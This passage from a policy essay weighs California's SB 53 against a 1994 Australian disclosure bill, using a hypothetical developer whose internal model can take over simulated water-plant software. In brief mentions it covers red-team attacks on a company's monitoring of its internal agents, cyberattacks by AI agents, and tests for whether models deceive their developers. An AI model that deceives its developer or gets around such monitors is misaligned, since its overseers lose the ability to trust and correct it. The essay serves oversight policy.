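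OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published evaluations under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, and described the new framework as explaining how its existing practices meet legal requirements. This answer is fair for cyberattacks and weapons, where a rating under another name might serve the same purpose. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no category for that risk.

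If OpenAI never assessed that risk under the new framework, it seems to have broken its promise. If it assessed the risk privately, it should still have published a summary of the results when it released each model. Its best defence would be that its other published tests amounted to the same assessment. A regulator could settle much of this by asking for the internal assessments, but SB 53 has no provision for ordering a company to hand them over.

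The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI, which had both written the framework and judged the model's abilities, replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

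Suing companies over such promises might encourage them to make vaguer ones. A developer that promises four specific ratings can break its promise on any of them, but it is nearly impossible to prove that a developer failed to "consider relevant risks". State baseline standards, which California's November report recommends, would reduce this incentive.

### Official action in California

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, reports that he also has leverage from a binding agreement OpenAI signed with him when it restructured in 2025, which included security commitments. That agreement may prove more useful than SB 53. The published accounts of his investigation don't mention the missing risk tiers,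 and the fines under SB 53 would total at most $3 million even if he proved all three alleged violations.

In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), so the state was still creating its enforcement staff after SB 53 took effect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, had predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That was a good forecast, as a nonprofit found the missing tiers by comparing OpenAI's public documents.

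Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public cannot easily find out, because companies' incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential. The state's first anonymised report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027. It may contain very little if officials read the threshold as narrowly as Snow did.

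The fullest study of SB 53's implementation is the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the law lets companies design their own safety practices while helping the government check their claims. In November, ten months after the law took effect, they wrote that several basic choices were still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

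The people who wrote this description of the law are well informed but not detached. One has since joined the emergency office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. Their description is also generous, because the law's provisions for trust are much stronger than those for verification. California has begun to correct this. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two new laws that set up a framework for independent audits and a registry of AI auditors, though a registry does not require developers to hire an auditor from it.

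### The cryptographic weaknesses

Wider publication would have been a mistake in at least one case. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first, but they did not name the algorithms or explain the methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

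No state AI law seems to have required a report of a weakness found in a laboratory, because such a weakness has not yet harmed anybody. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required one.

The companies had a strong case for secrecy. Publishing a method would help attackers at once, while replacing cryptography takes months or years. Even the name of an algorithm could be a useful hint to someone with a capable model. But secrecy prevents a bank that relies on an affected algorithm from judging its own risk, and the public has to trust companies that caused some of the alarm. Britain's cybersecurity agency provided a partial check. According to The Record, it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, but it was relying on a briefing from the US government.

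According to a summary by Digg, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret that the public does not share. Secrecy of this kind should have an end date. Both companies plan to complete their move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. That would be a sensible time to review what they can publish.

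### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two months earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported on October 9 that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

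The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing what an outside evaluation requires, especially if the rule is vague. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the three shared and what their instructions were, and OpenAI considers that information sensitive.

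SB 53 might not protect them even if their account is right. Its reversed burden of proof helps only an employee who was dismissed over a protected disclosure. The committee's 2025 analysis says such a disclosure may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or certain colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem, and it does not list METR. The disclosure must also concern a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which would exclude many ordinary arguments about whether a safeguard works.

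METR has no protection either. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. A developer could respond to an unwelcome finding by refusing to work with the evaluator again.

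## Applying the 1994 design to AI developers

Nobody seems to have proposed Kernot's bill as a model for AI law, so how it would work there can only be inferred from the bill's text and existing AI laws. It would at least have covered AI companies, because it applied to "any person or organisation", according to Kernot's speech, which the House of Representatives Committee of Privileges reprinted.

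### From ministers to companies

Some parts of section 11A dealt with problems that only ministers cause. For example, it protected officials who had obeyed a minister. In his advice to the Australian Senate, Harry Evans saw no reason to protect anyone else in this way, because only ministers can use membership of the other House as protection.

Requiring a House to vote before a prosecution also makes less sense for companies. The requirement kept ministers from blocking cases against their own government. When a company refuses to disclose information, an attorney general will often decide whether to prosecute more fairly than a legislature, whose members may have campaigned against the company or taken its donations. A vote would still be useful if the prosecutor answered to a president who favoured the company.

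The arguments for reversing the burden of proof on Tarn Chemicals apply at least as strongly to a leading AI developer. But the bill's $25,000 fine would be absurdly small for such a company. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer under SB 53, takes in that much about every 26 minutes.

AI developers also tend to justify secrecy differently from ministers. A minister who withholds cabinet papers typically says that officials would otherwise stop writing frankly, which is nearly impossible to check. An AI developer is more likely to say that a document would help attackers. Experts can sometimes test that claim, and the harm would be to the public, so the claim falls fairly naturally under the bill's public-interest defence.

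### A dangerous test result

Suppose a company called Skerry AI has an unreleased model that it uses for its own research. On March 1, 2027, the company's testers finish checking whether the model can take over the control software of water companies. Working alone, the model succeeds at 31 of 40 simulated plants, sometimes through flaws unknown to the software's makers.

The testers write a 50-page report. It has 25 pages of results, 15 on Skerry's safeguards and when its managers learned of the danger, and 10 that describe the attacks in detail. In April a newspaper mentions the test. On April 14 a committee of the California Assembly demands the report within two weeks, and Skerry refuses, saying the report would help attackers.

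Under SB 53 alone, Skerry does not have to file an incident report about the test, because the model has not hurt anyone or deceived Skerry, and nobody has stolen it. Skerry may owe the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary at the end of March, but only if it has assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally. It could argue that the test instead assessed what customers might do with the model after its release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that SB 53 also does not specify what information about internal use a company must disclose.

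The committee might never see the summary. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets officials send the Legislature incident reports and employees' reports, but the clause does not mention summaries of internal risk. Another clause limits access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 also does not let the committee order the report. California's Legislature has a general subpoena power under other laws, but these do not seem to include a procedure for testing Skerry's claim about attackers.

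If Skerry releases the model on September 1, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, with any redactions it considers necessary, but it doesn't have to publish one if it never releases the model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, because the summaries must include results, but in this case the state would learn only what Skerry chose to summarise.

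Suppose California had enacted section 11A instead of SB 53. Skerry would not have to report to anyone in March, and if the newspaper had missed the story, the committee would have had no reason to ask. But once the committee made its order, Skerry's refusal on April 28 would be an offence unless Skerry could prove the public-interest defence. The Assembly would vote on May 17 to prosecute. If the case moved as fast as the US Senate's suit against Backpage, a judge would rule on February 14, 2028, ten months after the order.

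| Date | SB 53 alone | The 1994 design |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027: test ends | No report due | No report due |
| March 31 | Skerry may owe the state a short summary | Nothing due |
| April 14: committee demands the report | Skerry can decline | Skerry must comply by April 28 or prove its defence |
| May 17 | Nothing happens | The Assembly votes to prosecute |
| September 1: model released | Skerry publishes a summary that it may redact | Nothing due |
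| February 14, 2028 | Nothing happens | A judge rules on the secrecy claim |

The judge reads the report in private. She puts the chance that secrecy is justified at 80 per cent for the attack details, 45 per cent for the pages on safeguards and 10 per cent for the results. If the committee ordered the three parts as separate documents, Skerry must hand over the results and the pages on safeguards but may keep the attack details secret. If a prosecutor had to disprove the justification beyond reasonable doubt, Skerry could probably keep all three secret.

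But section 11A's defence concerns the disclosure of "a document" and does not provide for splitting one. If the committee ordered the whole report, the ten pages of attack details might be enough to acquit Skerry. The court could make orders only after the prosecution had proved an offence, so it apparently could not then give the committee the other 40 pages. A careful committee would leave the attack details out of its order. A modern law should let the judge release part of a document.

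Even with a well-drafted order, the committee gets its 40 pages almost a year after the test and more than five months after the release. SB 53 may give officials a vague warning much sooner. Neither law gives a regulator the full report while Skerry is deciding whether to release the model, when it would be most useful.

The 1994 design would have worked better in the real dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. The Midas Project had already identified which ratings OpenAI had failed to publish, so a committee would have known what to order. A rating on a three-tier scale would also probably not have helped an attacker.

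Attorney General Rob Bonta may now get some of OpenAI's documents through a lawsuit instead. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that he sued the company in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, and each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other. But that suit followed actual attacks, and Bonta would have much less to sue over with Skerry's water test, which has not harmed anyone.

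### What developers should disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does work such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also use it. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting on a model's internal work by selling access to it.

They want developers to report on such models after any significant change in use, and at least every 90 days. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, what the company uses them for, the safeguards on them and the company's rules for its staff. Four questions come first:

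- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it have for internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

An honest answer to the second question would have disclosed Skerry's water test to officials, or at least its conclusion. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. The paper argues for regular reports rather than reports tied to releases, because a company may use a model for months of research that no release document describes.

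Some evidence suggests that confidential access works. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But companies can refuse access or limit what the evaluator investigates, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

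The paper is less convincing on enforcement. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that could later expose them. But DuPont and Cruise both left the worst facts out of what they told regulators. Charnock and colleagues also admit that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models. A regulator with the power to order documents could compare Skerry's report with the test results behind it, which would make misleading omissions much riskier.

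The proposal covers the demand for information and its recipients. For now, it lets developers decide which details to publish and which to share privately. It doesn't include a penalty, a burden of proof or a procedure for ruling on a disputed claim of secrecy.

California's November 2026 recommendations would give outsiders more access to the company. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would test models throughout their development and give state regulators unredacted findings. A verifier might have learned of Skerry's test in March without relying on a newspaper report. CalMatters lists further proposals, including a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and disclosure of how much computing power a company uses to automate AI development.

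Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The published summaries of Newsom's recommendations describe a stronger demand for information and a better-informed regulator, but do not specify who would have to prove that a finding should stay secret from the Legislature or the public.

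### Which parts to use

A regulator is better suited to receive routine reports about models, because it can employ people who understand the models and does not need to publish what it learns. A committee is better suited to particular inquiries, including those into the regulator. If the emergency office interprets its reporting threshold too narrowly, as it may have done after the Hugging Face attack, only somebody outside the office is likely to challenge that interpretation.

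The law should combine a standing duty to report with a power to order developers to produce documents. The chemical law's trigger would suit tests like Skerry's. A developer would have to report any result that reasonably supported the conclusion that its model could cause a catastrophe, even if the model had never caused harm. With a 72-hour deadline, the regulator would learn of the water test by March 4 and could order the full report that week. SB 53 should also let officials send summaries of internal risk to a legislative committee that agreed to keep them confidential.

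The penalty for refusing to disclose should be civil, at least in the United States. Section 11A relied on a judge sitting without a jury, but anyone charged with a misdemeanour in California can insist on a jury trial. Jurors might then have to read how to attack a water plant, and the right to a public trial would make it difficult to keep the public out. A judge can decide an application for a court order without a jury, and losing a dispute over secrecy would not lead to a criminal record.

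A company that defied the court's order could face a daily penalty based on its revenue. A penalty of 0.1 per cent of annual revenue would be $500,000 a day for a company with revenue of $500 million, and $30 million a day for one with $30 billion. Criminal penalties would still be appropriate for lying to the regulator or destroying documents.

SB 53's grounds for redaction are a reasonable start, but they include interests such as cybersecurity and public safety without setting a threshold of harm. A better test would be whether the information would give an attacker significant help that public sources do not. Trade secrets would limit who could read a document but would not justify withholding it from a regulator. The law should also allow redaction for unforeseen dangers, provided that the developer explains the particular harm.

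As with Tarn, the developer should have to prove the harm, and the committee should have to prove its need. With AI, however, both may be unaware of what attackers already know. If Skerry found a flaw in water software, a security agency might know that a foreign government was already exploiting it. The judge should be able to hear from such an agency in private.

A judge should make the final decision, with help from a technical adviser. California is creating a pool of possible advisers. The state must publish its criteria for approving independent verification organisations by May 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The new auditor rules also bar anyone from auditing work they had material responsibility for at the company in the previous 12 months.

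These organisations might still be reluctant to offend the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The November recommendations suggest that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, and courts could choose their advisers in the same way. A technical arbiter sitting alone would be faster than a judge but could not easily enforce a ruling. Congress could realistically use a committee of legislators with security clearance, but few state legislators have it.

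Employees need more protection than the 1994 bill offered. Section 11A would not have stopped prosecutors from charging a junior engineer who obeyed a boss. A modern law should address disclosure orders to the company and excuse employees who refuse to comply because the company told them to.

A disclosure law for AI developers should also protect the person who tells the committee what to ask for. SB 53's protections do not cover warnings to a legislative committee. California's general whistleblower law covers testimony to public bodies about suspected violations of the law, but Skerry's test did not violate any law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified for its protections.

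The November recommendations would extend these protections to contractors and former employees. This is sensible because former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary and may be more willing to talk. Outside evaluators need protection too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported safe harbours for them, meaning protection from legal action over good-faith testing. SB 53 drew on that report but did not include safe harbours.

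### Judges, delays and leaks

The House of Representatives committee doubted in 1994 that judges were well equipped to rule on government secrets. AI need not make the task harder for them. The judge in Skerry's case must decide whether particular pages would help someone attack a water plant, which does not require understanding how the model works. An adviser can sometimes answer that question by experiment.

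Suppose 20 skilled testers attack a simulated plant using only Skerry's results, and another 20 also have the disputed pages. If three testers in the first group succeed and 14 in the second, the pages are clearly dangerous. If only four in the second group succeed, Skerry's claim looks weak. Such an experiment takes time and reveals the secret to more people, and nobody should try it with a biological weapon. A judge might also trust the developer's experts too readily, as American judges often seem to trust officials in freedom of information cases. That is probably a bigger danger than a judge failing to understand the evidence.

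Delay is a more serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6, so a ruling that took ten months could easily concern a model the company had already replaced. Disclosing an old test would still show what managers knew and whether they acted responsibly, but it would come too late to influence the release.

Under the November recommendations, a state order to shut down a dangerous model would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. Disclosure could avoid delay in the same way. Skerry would give the full report to the court within seven days of the committee's order, by April 21, and then argue about who else could read it. This would also stop anyone from destroying the report during the dispute.

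The law could then set a 30-day deadline for a ruling. If the judge missed it, the results would go to the committee in confidence, but the attack details would remain sealed. Skerry's committee would have the results by May 21, more than three months before the release. The company might appeal, and a higher court might suspend the deadline because an appeal would achieve little once the committee had read the results. Still, the committee would have a reasonable chance of getting them in time.

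Legislatures sometimes leak, and a leak about AI can be unusually damaging because anyone with a capable model may be able to use the information immediately. The best precaution is to withhold the attack details from legislators, who rarely need them to decide whether Skerry behaved responsibly. The judge or regulator can confirm that the ten pages contain what Skerry says they do.

The damage also depends on what leaks. If someone publishes a way around the safeguards on a model that runs only on Skerry's computers, Skerry can try to block it the same day. But it cannot recall stolen weights, and water companies may need months to fix a flaw in their software. A judge should therefore consider how quickly anyone could repair the harm, and secrecy about a software flaw should normally end once users have had time to install the fix.

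### Avoided tests, trivial reports and trade secrets

A company that must report bad test results has a reason to avoid testing. Charnock and colleagues raise the related worry that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. The danger seems smaller for tests of ability, because companies want to know what their models can do and often advertise the results. It is greater for tests of whether a model deceives its developer or whether the safeguards work, because a bad result on those only embarrasses the company.

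As with chemicals, the law should require those tests, grant use protection to the company's first report, and punish concealment more heavily than delay. Independent verifiers could run some of the tests. A company could still design a test that was unlikely to find anything, so somebody with technical knowledge would have to check the tests as well as the results.

Companies may also report too much. If a loosely written duty had covered even one in a thousand of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face attack, the company would have filed 141 reports, and officials might have spent weeks finding the few that mattered. The law could require immediate reports only for serious results and actual intrusions, and a quarterly count of lesser events. Orders for production avoid this problem because a committee receives only what it asks for, though it may ask for too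 much.

Commercial secrecy is the hardest problem, because a developer can nearly always claim that keeping a commercial secret serves the public interest. Skerry might argue that disclosing its training methods would harm national security by helping a Chinese competitor, whose success would weaken the United States. This may be partly true, but the same argument would cover almost everything a leading AI company knows.

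Charnock and colleagues note that information about how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not reveal a specific weakness, whereas details of the monitors that catch attackers or misbehaving models might. A judge should therefore be more sceptical when Skerry says that disclosing its training methods would help attackers than when it says the same about its monitors.

Skerry should also have to make its claim page by page and explain why confidential disclosure to the regulator would not be safe enough. If it is worried about competitors, letting a few officials read the report under a duty of secrecy does little harm. If it fears embarrassment because the report shows managers ignored a warning for six weeks, it has no good ground for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality can protect a company's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from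 finding its practices inadequate.
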